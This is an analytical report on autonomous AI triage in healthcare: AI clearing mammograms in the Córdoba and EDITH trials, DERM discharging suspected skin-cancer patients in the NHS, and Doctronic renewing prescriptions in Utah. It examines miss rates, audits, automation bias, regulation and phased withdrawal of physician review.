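A programme could avoid most of this loss by hiding the AI's result until the radiologist has recorded a decision. The radiologist would then lose the AI's help, but that help adds little on a mammogram where the AI has flagged nothing. The programme would also have to mix low-risk mammograms with others, because a reading list known to contain only low-risk ones would reveal the result. Mixing would also reduce the low-prevalence effect seen in baggage screening.

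*Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulated several ways of combining AI with human readers. Automation bias worsened results when several people read a mammogram but improved them when only one did. A likely reason is that two readers who follow the same AI tend to make the same mistakes, so the second adds less, while a single reader benefits from following an AI that is usually right. MASAI's good results with a single reader are consistent with this, although its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

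### EDITH

The EDITH trial began inviting women in November 2026 in Cambridge, the first of 30 planned sites, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. It randomly assigns one of four AI systems to each centre. NHS England expects nearly 700,000 women to take part and says that a specialist will still see every scan.

The plan in ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), a trial registration, assigns whole clinic days at random to one of three arrangements:

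- Two people read each mammogram, as now.
- One person reads it, and the AI then acts as the second reader.
- The AI reads it first. One person reads it if the AI's score is low and two if the score is high. A very high score always leads to arbitration.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested the second arrangement retrospectively in Britain and found that human readings fell by 46%. The reduction was less than 50% because the AI excluded 8.7% of cases, which still needed two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other.

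EDITH will treat mammograms that the AI cannot read in the same way, including many from women with breast implants. Two people will read them, and the researchers will count the results in the group assigned to the woman's clinic day. The comparison will therefore include the work that unreadable images create.

The researchers want to know whether either AI arrangement finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women. They will accept at most two extra recalls per 1,000. AITIC's strategy added about seven, so it would have exceeded that limit.

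EDITH can help to estimate how many cancers would be missed if nobody read low-risk mammograms, but it cannot show this directly because a single reader still checks them. Any cancer that this reader finds after a low AI score is one that autonomous triage would have missed. The number of cancers found this way may be too low, because readers in the triage group can see the AI's result and may trust it too much.

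The follow-up will take longer than in Sweden because England screens women every three years. If the last women join in November 2028 as planned, the full count of interval cancers can't be ready before late 2031. The AI companies will probably have replaced the current versions of their software by then.

### Objections to leaving mammograms unread

One obstacle is regulatory. ScreenPoint says Transpara's American clearance and European certificate cover it only as an aid to a doctor reading the mammogram, not for autonomous use. A clinic that copied AITIC's strategy without the parallel readings would therefore be using Transpara for an unapproved purpose.

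That could change if the company applies for wider approval. The American regulator let AutoPap clear cervical smears after its maker submitted data on about 31,500 slides, roughly as many cases as AITIC had. But AITIC tested version 1.7, and version 2.1 has been available to clinics since December 2024. The Norwegian comparison suggests the newer version would miss fewer of the cancers that radiologists can find, at least on two-dimensional images. A regulator should ask for a prospective test of the version on sale, with separate results for tomosynthesis.

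Liability is harder to settle from a clinical trial. When a radiologist overlooks a cancer, a court can ask whether a competent colleague would have seen it. If nobody read the mammogram, a patient's lawyer may argue that the decision not to look was negligent, particularly if the cancer is obvious in hindsight. The clinic's position would be even weaker if it had used the software outside its approved purpose. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that Elías-Cabot and colleagues called for research on the legal and safety questions.

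A clinic could reply that the AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading in Córdoba missed, and that nearly all the cancers on cleared mammograms were missed by one of the two standard readers. This is a fair defence of the whole strategy but a weaker defence of the clearing rule, because the clinic could have used the AI to help its radiologists and still had them read every mammogram.

Nobody yet knows how women would react to having no radiologist read their mammograms. Women in Córdoba agreed to take part in a trial in which two radiologists read every mammogram. EDITH will record how many women opt out and why, but they will be deciding about a service with a guaranteed human reader. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells them that the AI is as accurate as a human expert at finding cancer in a mammogram. A woman who accepts AI on those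 terms might still object to having no human reader.

Women's views matter for safety as well as consent, because screening works only if women attend. In AITIC, the 11 missed cancers equalled about 5% of the number the AI strategy found. If one woman in 20 stopped attending because AI alone might read her mammogram, and these women had an average risk of cancer, the programme would miss about as many cancers again.

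A programme could offer a human reading to any woman who asked for one. If 10% of the women with low scores asked for a single reading, a programme the size of AITIC would do about 2,000 extra readings and keep 95% of the savings. The offer would also help a British service meet its legal duty to provide human intervention in automated decisions, but only if women know about it before they get their results.

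The programme would still need an audit, since it would no longer have second readings to reveal misses. At the miss rate seen in AITIC, a random 10% audit of cleared mammograms in a programme as large as Norway's would find about nine cancers a year. A unit the size of Córdoba's would find one about every 20 months, far too few to notice a change. Units would have to pool their audits and link cleared mammograms to cancer registries to count interval cancers too.

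## Suspected skin cancer in the NHS

Since December 2024, a London hospital has used software to discharge some patients with suspected skin cancer without a dermatologist looking at their images. This goes further than the Córdoba trial, in which two radiologists still read every mammogram that the AI would have cleared. The software is DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), from the British company Skin Analytics. The patients it assesses are at higher risk than women attending routine breast screening, because a GP has already seen something suspicious.

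GPs in the UK urgently refer about 720,000 people a year for suspected skin cancer, and about 6% of them turn out to have it, according to NICE's *Committee discussion*. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. The NHS aims to diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days. In 2023/24, 120,000 of the more than 650,000 people referred waited longer than that, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

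### From photograph to discharge

At Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, the patient first gets a text message with a link to a medical history questionnaire. They then go to an imaging hub, where a medical photographer takes pictures of the suspicious mole or patch with an iPhone and a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens for examining skin. The photographer uploads the pictures to Skin Analytics' platform, according to *CWFT Case Study*, an account of the hospital's pilot.

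DERM cannot assess lesions that are hidden by hair or on the palms, soles, nails or mucous membranes, so staff exclude them. NICE reports that such exclusions removed between 16% and 27% of lesions in studies, and about 25% in NHS use. A dermatologist can assess many of these lesions from photographs (teledermatology).

DERM gives each remaining lesion one of seven labels. Three are the main skin cancers: melanoma (the most serious), squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma. The others are intra-epidermal carcinoma, actinic keratosis, atypical naevus and benign. According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), DERM labels a lesion with features of more than one type as the most serious of them.

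If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with a normal result and advice to come back if the lesion changes. With any other label, a dermatologist looks at the pictures and decides what to do next. Patients must consent before the hospital uses DERM, and some refuse to let it decide alone.

### The second read

When Chelsea and Westminster first used DERM, a dermatologist employed by Skin Analytics checked every case the software had marked for discharge, so the arrangement was per-case review. The pilot discharged 21% of patients, and Skin Analytics' *Chelsea & Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Hospital* estimated that the figure could rise to 38% without the check. On that estimate, the second readers stopped about 45% of the patients DERM had marked for discharge from being discharged.

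*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023), by Thomas and others, covers DERM's early use at two NHS hospitals. NICE notes that second readers there overturned 40% to 50% of discharges. Most of those patients cannot have had cancer, since DERM detected at least 96% of the cancers in the study. The readers may have been cautious or seen a non-cancerous condition that needed treatment.

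Zaman, Fearfield and Thomas report in *Steps Towards Safely Deploying the World's First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital dropped the second read in December 2024. As evidence, they cite DERM's 97.3% sensitivity to skin cancer during a two-year collaboration with the company, and data from more than 135,000 NHS patients. The hospital still sends patients with darker skin to a consultant for a second opinion. Its sister hospital, West Middlesex, began discharging patients without involving a dermatologist in July 2025 (Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology*, 2025).

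Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, commissioned by NHS England, also supported the change. It analysed 33,693 lesions, including 835 melanomas, and put DERM's negative predictive value for melanoma at 99.8%. The figure for dermatologists seeing patients in person was 98.9%, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics DERM AI melanoma tool*. Edge Health adjusted for differences in prevalence, but the comparison was indirect because the dermatologists' figure came from published studies of other patients.

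The company charges £17 for a second read. Its latest data suggest that about one in 200 lesions cleared by DERM is a skin cancer and one in 1,000 is a melanoma. A service would therefore spend £3,400 on second reads for each cancer among its cleared lesions, or £17,000 for each melanoma. If readers still overturned 45% of discharges, they would also send 90 lesions for further assessment for each cancer, or 450 for each melanoma. A hospital that drops the check saves more by avoiding these extra assessments than by avoiding the reading fees.

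### Accuracy against dermatologists

Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists on the same lesions. Marsden, who led both, works for Skin Analytics. The table gives sensitivity and specificity for skin cancer, as NICE reports them.

| | DERM-003 | DERM-005 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Dermatologist in person | Teledermatology |
| DERM's sensitivity | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Dermatologists' sensitivity | 93.8% | 97.0% |
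| DERM's specificity | 45.0% | 73.3% |
| Dermatologists' specificity | 77.4% | 71.9% |

The differences in sensitivity could easily be due to chance. DERM-005 seems to have included only about 67 cancers, judging by its confidence intervals, so the gap of three percentage points amounts to two cancers. NICE found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, but neither study tested whether the two were equivalent. The gap in specificity in DERM-003 is much too large to be due to chance. A dermatologist who saw those patients in person would have cleared many more harmless lesions than DERM did.

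Small studies can also produce perfect scores. *AI software shows significant improvement in skin cancer detection* (EADV, 2023), a press release from the European dermatology academy, reported that the software detected 100% of melanomas (59 of 59). By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%.

The largest set of figures comes from Skin Analytics' own monitoring of its product, DERM, in use. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence as a Medical Device*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, reports on 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed between December 2023 and November 2025. Outcomes were known for 90,236 of them. All the authors work for the company. In the table below, the count of invasive melanomas comes from Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*, and the last column is calculated from the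 sensitivities.

| | Lesions | Sensitivity | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1,889 | 96.9% | About 59 |
| of which invasive | 1,041 | 98.1% | About 20 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98.1% | About 44 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 97.9% | About 114 |

About two thirds of the missed melanomas were in situ, meaning they had not yet grown into the deeper skin. These are easier to cure, but some become invasive if left untreated.

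McLauchlan and colleagues report that 0.5% of the lesions DERM cleared were skin cancers and 0.1% were melanomas. DERM missed roughly 220 cancers, which implies that it cleared about 43,000 lesions. Skin cancers made up 10.8% of the lesions with a known outcome, so clearing 43,000 at random would have missed about 4,600. The software is clearly useful, but the fact that 99.9% of cleared lesions were not melanomas is less impressive than it sounds, because 98% of the lesions were not melanomas to begin with.

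### The misses that nobody biopsied

A biopsy can settle whether a referred lesion is cancer, but doctors rarely biopsy lesions that look harmless. McLauchlan and colleagues dealt with this verification bias by including only lesions that a dermatologist had also reviewed. For lesions without a biopsy, they treated the dermatologist's benign diagnosis as correct.

The study counted a miss only if the second reader became suspicious and a biopsy found cancer. If the dermatologist agreed with DERM that a melanoma was benign, the study recorded a correct all-clear. At least in the Chelsea and Westminster pilot, the readers could also see which cases DERM had marked for discharge, since their job was to confirm those results. The breast screening experiments suggest that seeing the AI's decision makes a reader less likely to find what it missed, although these readers overturned nearly half of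 the discharges, so they were not approving them automatically.

NICE's external reviewers estimated that if DERM alone has a sensitivity of 95%, a second read raises it to about 98%, so the reader catches three in five of the cancers DERM misses. If the same was true in the company's data, the 220 known misses were only 60% of the real number, or about 370. The miss rate among cleared lesions would then be about 0.85% instead of 0.5%, and DERM's sensitivity to skin cancer about 96% instead of 98%.

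Researchers can avoid the problem by studying only lesions that doctors have already chosen to biopsy. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports that Marsden and others did this with a version called DERM+. Among 992 lesions with usable images, DERM+ detected 93.7% of the 126 melanomas, missing eight, and recognised only 24.4% of the harmless lesions. If it labelled every cancer it missed as benign, roughly one in 13 of its all-clears was wrong.

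That rate would be alarming in ordinary use, but more than half of these lesions were cancers. They were also harder to judge than the average referral, since a doctor had been worried enough about each one to remove or biopsy it. The study has a better reference standard than the company's monitoring, which covers more typical patients. Neither measures the miss rate among people whom DERM discharges on its own.

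### How many discharged patients have cancer

The first results from patients discharged without a dermatologist came out in October 2026. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that Thomas and colleagues followed 8,391 patients on the autonomous pathway at two hospitals, where 86% of patients consented to it. After exclusions, DERM discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other, or between 2,100 and 2,600 people in total.

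The next day, Skin Analytics (2026) announced that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England would start using DERM that autumn. The company expects this to free about 27,000 appointments a year. The table assumes that each freed appointment represents one discharged patient with one lesion. The last row assumes that DERM discharges 30% of all 650,000 urgent referrals, the share NHS England estimates it could discharge.

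| | People discharged | With skin cancer, at 0.5% | With melanoma, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hospitals in the study | 2,100–2,600 | 10–13 | 2–3 |
| South East, per year | 27,000 | 135 | 27 |
| England, per year | 195,000 | 975 | 195 |

If second readers found only three in five of DERM's misses, the South East would discharge about 230 people a year with skin cancer instead of 135. If cancer is less common among the region's patients than in the company's data, the number could be well below 135.

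Dermatologists also miss cancers, so not all of these misses are additional. In DERM-005, teledermatology missed about half as many cancers as DERM, and in DERM-003 the dermatologist missed more than DERM did. Most of the missed cancers would be basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread, so a delay of several months matters much less than it would for an invasive melanoma.

### Finding the misses afterwards

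Thomas and colleagues found that false negatives were rare and saw no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up". HealthDay gives neither the number of misses nor the length of the follow-up. If the hospitals were Chelsea and Westminster and West Middlesex, as seems likely, no patient can have been followed for more than about 22 months, and many were followed for much less. Only two or three melanomas would be expected among the people discharged, so a short follow-up could easily find none.

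A missed cancer is discovered only when the patient notices a change and goes back to a doctor. Some patients will delay because they were told the lesion was harmless. Others may be diagnosed at a different hospital, which has no reason to tell the first.

Linking the records to a cancer registry would find many of these people. The hospital would send the registry a list of everyone DERM had discharged, and the registry would return any later diagnoses of skin cancer. Staff would then check the position of each cancer against the original photographs, because a new melanoma on the back is no evidence that DERM misclassified a mole on the arm. They would need to do the same for patients whom dermatologists had discharged, to find out whether DERM's patients did any worse. Some cancers would still take years to appear.

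NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) lists England's National Cancer Registration and Analysis Service as a possible data source. The necessary records exist, but no linked results for patients discharged by DERM seem to have been published.

A random audit would give an earlier warning. The English eye screening programme re-reads 10% of its normal results. Doing the same in the South East would require 2,700 second reads a year, costing about £46,000 at the company's price. The sample would include about 14 skin cancers, only about three of them melanomas, and dermatologists might recognise eight of the 14. The region could detect a large rise in missed skin cancers within a year, but would need several years of data or a bigger sample to say much about melanoma.

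If hospitals drop the second read entirely, the company also loses its main source of data on misses. McLauchlan and colleagues could calculate a miss rate only because dermatologists had reviewed the lesions DERM cleared. As more hospitals stop these reviews, the published rate will increasingly reflect only the hospitals that still do them.

### NICE's conditional approval

In August 2024, NICE proposed requiring more research on DERM before the NHS could use it (NICE, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions within the urgent suspected skin cancer pathway*, 2024). The final guidance, published on 1 May 2025, allows the NHS to use it for three years while the company collects evidence. The change followed a procedural complaint. A panel decided that NICE's committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, under which DERM would have qualified.

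The guidance covers adults whom a GP has referred urgently, at hospitals with a teledermatology service. NICE tells hospitals to monitor DERM's accuracy regularly and to have a professional review the results of people with black or brown skin. For everyone else, hospitals are to use a second read "when necessary". NHS England suggests that each hospital start with a second read for these patients and drop it once staff are confident in how they are using the software. Neither body says how many cases staff should review before dropping it, or what miss rate would be low enough to do so.

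NICE revised its evidence requirements for DERM in March 2026. The company must still show how DERM affects appointments, biopsies, costs and the time it takes to diagnose or discharge a patient, and how accurate it is on black and brown skin. It must collect data both with and without a second read. But NICE now classes a comparison of DERM's accuracy with teledermatology's as supporting evidence rather than essential, because it considers the existing evidence on this point good but indirect. This assessment seems too generous, because the direct comparison in DERM-005 includes so few cancers and nobody has reported outcomes for discharged patients over several years.

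DERM's legal status is more settled. Skin Analytics' *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS FT pioneers autonomous AI dermatology* cites NHS England's February 2024 clarification that AI making diagnoses alone needs either a British mark in Class IIa or a European CE mark in Class III, the EU's highest risk class for medical devices. DERM had the British mark when Chelsea and Westminster dropped the second read, and it received the European mark in early 2025. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced that DERM Zero, a version that works with an ordinary smartphone and no dermatoscope, was now covered in Class III too. The NHS figures come from images taken with a dermatoscope, so they do not give a miss rate for DERM Zero.

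### Dermatologists' objections

The British Association of Dermatologists responded to the guidance by recommending that every patient have some input from a dermatologist until there is more evidence, according to The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*. Two months later, in *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK's most common cancer safely* (2025), the association asked for stronger regulation, better data and more training. Skin Analytics replies that DERM performs at least as well as a dermatologist and that waiting harms patients. The association's position would rule out autonomous triage, but a hospital could meet part of the concern with an audit and registry linkage.

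The best-known gap in the evidence concerns darker skin. DERM-003 included no one with black skin, and only 1% of people in DERM-005 had it. The company's more recent data show no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but there are few to miss, since less than 0.5% of skin cancers diagnosed in Britain are in Black and Asian people. If the company's 9,742 cancers had the same mix, fewer than 49 would be in these groups. Even catching 49 out of 49 would be compatible with a true miss rate of 6%.

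Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* answers that nothing suggests DERM does worse on darker skin, and describes the second read for these patients as guidance that hospitals can consider locally. The company also argues that the present system fails these patients, and told NICE that a third of the most dangerous skin cancers end up on non-urgent waiting lists, where Black and Asian patients are over-represented. That is a good reason to assess more of them quickly, but it doesn't justify skipping the second read. The check would cost little, since these patients are a small share of referrals, and it would supply the missing data.

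Dermatologists who advised NICE also worried about patients with skin conditions other than cancer. DERM can recognise only a few kinds of harmless lesion. A dermatologist might diagnose an inflammatory skin condition and start treatment at the first appointment, whereas a patient cleared by DERM may have to go back to the GP and join the non-urgent queue. In Thomas and colleagues' study, 12% of patients on the autonomous pathway had routine follow-up, compared with 27% under ordinary teledermatology. This suggests that DERM is not simply moving work to another clinic, although the figure may leave out patients who returned to their GP.

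DERM also assesses only the lesion that someone photographs, as does teledermatology. A dermatologist who meets the patient can examine the rest of the skin and may find a melanoma that neither the patient nor the GP had noticed. The advisers accepted that clinics are currently too busy to examine everyone this way. GPs can still send people with several suspicious lesions or a history of skin cancer straight to an in-person appointment. No accuracy study of photographed lesions counts a melanoma elsewhere on the body as a miss. Researchers could count these melanomas if they used registry linkage to record every later melanoma and compared patients discharged by DERM with similar patients whom a dermatologist had examined in person.

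## Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing software that renews prescriptions, mostly for long-term conditions, made by a company called Doctronic. The state plans to withdraw human review in three steps. Its contract sets how many cases a person must check before the software can work with less review, which the guidance on DERM does not specify.

Patients began using the software around the start of 2026, and physicians were still approving every renewal in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

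Clearing a case here means renewing a prescription, and a miss is a renewal that a physician should have reviewed first. A referral can also do harm, because the patient may run out of medicine while waiting. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle blames 125,000 preventable American deaths a year on people not taking their medication, and about 30% of that problem on obstacles to getting a prescription. Even if both figures are right, they don't show how many deaths easier renewals would prevent. After about three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

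### From the request to the pharmacy

The patient proves their identity online and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a service that holds records of dispensed medicines. It then asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests.

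If the answers fit its guidelines, the software approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it refers the case to a physician, which Utah calls escalation. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The about 190 permitted drugs include blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician. A pharmacist handles every prescription, even when no physician reviews it, but does not repeat the interview and may know little about the patient's recent health.

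If the software cannot read the label or match the name on it, the patient sees a message saying that it can't help and giving an email address for technical support. This prevents renewals based on a misread label, but the case does not go to a physician, even though the patient still needs the medicine.

### Three phases of review

The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The document still has "draft" in its heading, but the state and the company signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025.

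| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after it takes effect |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Autonomous triage would begin in phase two, because the patient could collect the medicine before a physician saw the case. The agreement sets no deadline for the physician's review. A late review can still help someone with a 90-day supply, but a patient who has started bleeding while taking a blood thinner may need help within hours.

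Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, not the first 250 patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally to move to phase two after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed the rule so that each group of medications now moves separately after 250 prescriptions of its own. The office must still approve each move.

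The new rule is much safer. Under the old rule, if blood thinners made up 4% of the first 250 prescriptions, the software could have begun renewing them on its own after physicians reviewed only ten. But if the new rule's groups match the classes in the agreement's drug list, the cardiovascular group contains more than 30 drugs, so physicians might review only a few prescriptions for some of them.

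Fierce Healthcare also reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. The office lists no change to that requirement, so the 10% figure probably applies to the third phase.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for passing. Officials can therefore decide what counts as good enough after they have seen the results. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, another company that renews prescriptions with AI. Physicians must agree with Legion's software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

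### What a clean record would prove

If physicians found no errors in a phase, the rule of three would give these upper limits on the software's error rate:

| Renewals reviewed without an error | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 250, as in phase one | 1.2% |
| 1,000, as in phase two | 0.3% |
| 50, a 5% audit of 1,000 renewals in a month | 6% |
| 100, a 10% audit of the same month | 3% |
| 600, a year of 5% audits | 0.5% |

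These limits are valid only if each renewal is a separate test. Pavelle says many patients come back for second and third prescriptions, and if the software has misunderstood a patient's kidney disease, it may get all three wrong. Three renewals for one person are therefore weaker evidence than one renewal each for three people.

Phase three could leave a serious problem unnoticed for months. If the software renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% of them are errors, a random 5% audit has only about a 39% chance of including any of the ten errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is an error, the chance falls to 5% in any month and is about 45% over a year.

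The agreement requires the monthly sample to be "structured", but not random. Doctronic could check more of the renewals for riskier drugs, as in a directed audit, and weight the results. The Utah Department of Commerce's later *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes the plan as random sampling. Either method works better than letting the company choose cases informally.

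### The first five months

Before the pilot, Doctronic relied mainly on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Pavelle and his co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, were among the study's authors. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the study provides little evidence of how well the AI decides whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

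Utah published results from its AI prescription renewal pilot in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. After a second physician reviewed those cases, 97% of all recommended renewals had approval from at least one of the two. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and the other 31% too cautious.

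Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size, so no margin of error can be calculated for these percentages. The table applies them to 1,000 hypothetical requests.

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated the case | 280 |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
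| Physician thought it too cautious | 87 |

The first physician would have held back 258 of the 1,000 requests, including 65 that the AI would have renewed. The AI escalated the other 193, so its sensitivity measured against that physician was 75%. Counting a renewal as a miss only when both physicians would have held it back raises the sensitivity to about 90%.

The 91% agreement rate is higher than the 75% sensitivity because most requests are routine. Software that renewed everything would have agreed with the first physician about 74% of the time. Doctronic's AI did clearly better, but physicians would have wanted to look further into about one in 11 of the renewals it recommended.

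Not all of these were dangerous. A physician who wants a recent blood test may still renew the prescription once the result arrives. But the AI should have escalated any renewal that needed a blood test first.

### How two physicians turned 91% into 97%

The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. This procedure could turn disagreements into agreements, so it could only raise the agreement rate or leave it unchanged. If each physician questioned 9% of renewals at random, the measured agreement rate would exceed 99%.

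Suppose the second physician had reviewed every recommended renewal and also questioned 9% of them. Both physicians questioned 3%, so each would have questioned another 6% alone, and at least one would have questioned 15%. Agreement with the AI would then be 85% if a renewal needed approval from both physicians, 91% if only one physician reviewed it, and 97% if approval from either was enough. The 91% figure is the fairest guide to how one physician would judge the AI's recommendations.

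The second physicians approved about two thirds of the renewals that the first had questioned. They may have had good reasons, but neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget mentions any blinding. A second physician who knew the procedure would have known that a colleague had questioned the renewal and that the AI had recommended it. Doctronic could have avoided this by mixing in renewals that the first physician had approved and hiding the decisions of both the AI and the first physician.

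*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that Utah officials prepared for the Medical Licensing Board, presents the results more favourably. It reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is plausible, because in the calculation above the two physicians would agree with each other on 88% of the renewals and each would agree with the AI on 91%. But the AI recommended renewal in all of these cases, so software that renewed every request would agree with the physicians just as often.

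The physicians worked for Doctronic, which needs good results to reach phase two. They questioned one in 11 renewals, so they were not approving everything automatically, but automation bias may still have swayed them in close cases. The state has begun an independent review, but its findings do not seem to be public yet. The most useful check would be for outside physicians to judge a random sample of the same cases without seeing any earlier decision.

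### What the reviewing physicians could not see

Physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the physician might not know about it.

Suppose a hospital stops a woman's blood pressure drug because her kidneys are failing, but she misunderstands and asks Doctronic to renew it. The old prescription can still look active in the dispensing record. The AI recommends renewal, the physician sees nothing wrong, and the case counts as an agreement between them. Other physicians reviewing the same information could make the same mistake.

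The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) acknowledges this weakness. It lists information that a full health record may contain but Surescripts does not reliably provide, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, pregnancies and hospital discharge notes. It also acknowledges that such information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for.

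The office nevertheless decided not to require access to records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video consultation, and note the reason if they decline both. It pointed out that American doctors often renew prescriptions without a full record, and that Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days on their own authority. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so requiring records could exclude some of the people who most need the service.

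These are good reasons not to demand more of the AI than of a busy clinic. The office also argued that records matter less because the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That argument is weaker, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the same memorandum gives as an example of a drug for which a kidney test is relevant.

The office also proposed new safeguards for some of the riskier drugs:

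- For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting medicines. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results and a physician visit at about 90 days.
- The AI could not renew short courses of steroids. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at 60 days and then every three months.
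- Patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of their first renewal.

Fixed rules like these are useful alongside a referral threshold because they apply even when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. They still depend on patients answering accurately. The state has also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing butalbital.

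### Measuring harm instead of agreement

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. That is reassuring about the AI and physicians working together, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the physicians, who could stop any renewal they thought unsafe. Some harm may also go unreported. For example, a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may not connect this with a renewal.

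Doctronic also used a published scale to rate the risk in cases where its physicians and its AI disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". The severity of these disagreements matters more to patients than the agreement rate, because one dangerous renewal could do more harm than many disagreements over a routine blood test. However, the company rated the cases itself, and the ratings could not cover errors that both the AI and the physician missed.

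A seeded test would measure some of those errors directly. Testers could play patients whose prescriptions should not be renewed, for example because of a new pregnancy or signs of internal bleeding, and mention the reason only if the software asks the right question. Doctronic could run this test without putting anyone at risk. The result would cover only the dangers the testers thought to include.

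Outside testers tried to manipulate the software and found potential weaknesses. The state concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. Such tests help guard against people trying to obtain drugs dishonestly, but they do not measure how well the AI questions an honest patient who leaves out something important.

Any measurement applies only to the settings in use at the time. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. If the AI could pick out exactly those cases, it would recommend renewal for about 81% of requests instead of 72%. In practice, it would probably also approve some requests it had been right to escalate. The state has said it is in no hurry to reduce this caution. If Doctronic changes the settings, physicians should again review every affected renewal before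 it goes out.

### The licensing board's demand

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep refilling without reassessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

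The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the board's role was advisory. It also said the program was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal, and it promised not to begin phase two until phase one had shown consistent safety.

The reply reasonably answers the demand for immediate suspension, but not the board's objection to the later stages, when physicians would review cases only after renewal and eventually wouldn't review most of them. Renewals in ordinary clinics can also be cursory, as the state noted in its May memorandum, so the fair comparison is with those renewals, not the full reassessment the board describes. Nobody has published that comparison for Utah.

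The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board in June, expressing concern and urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

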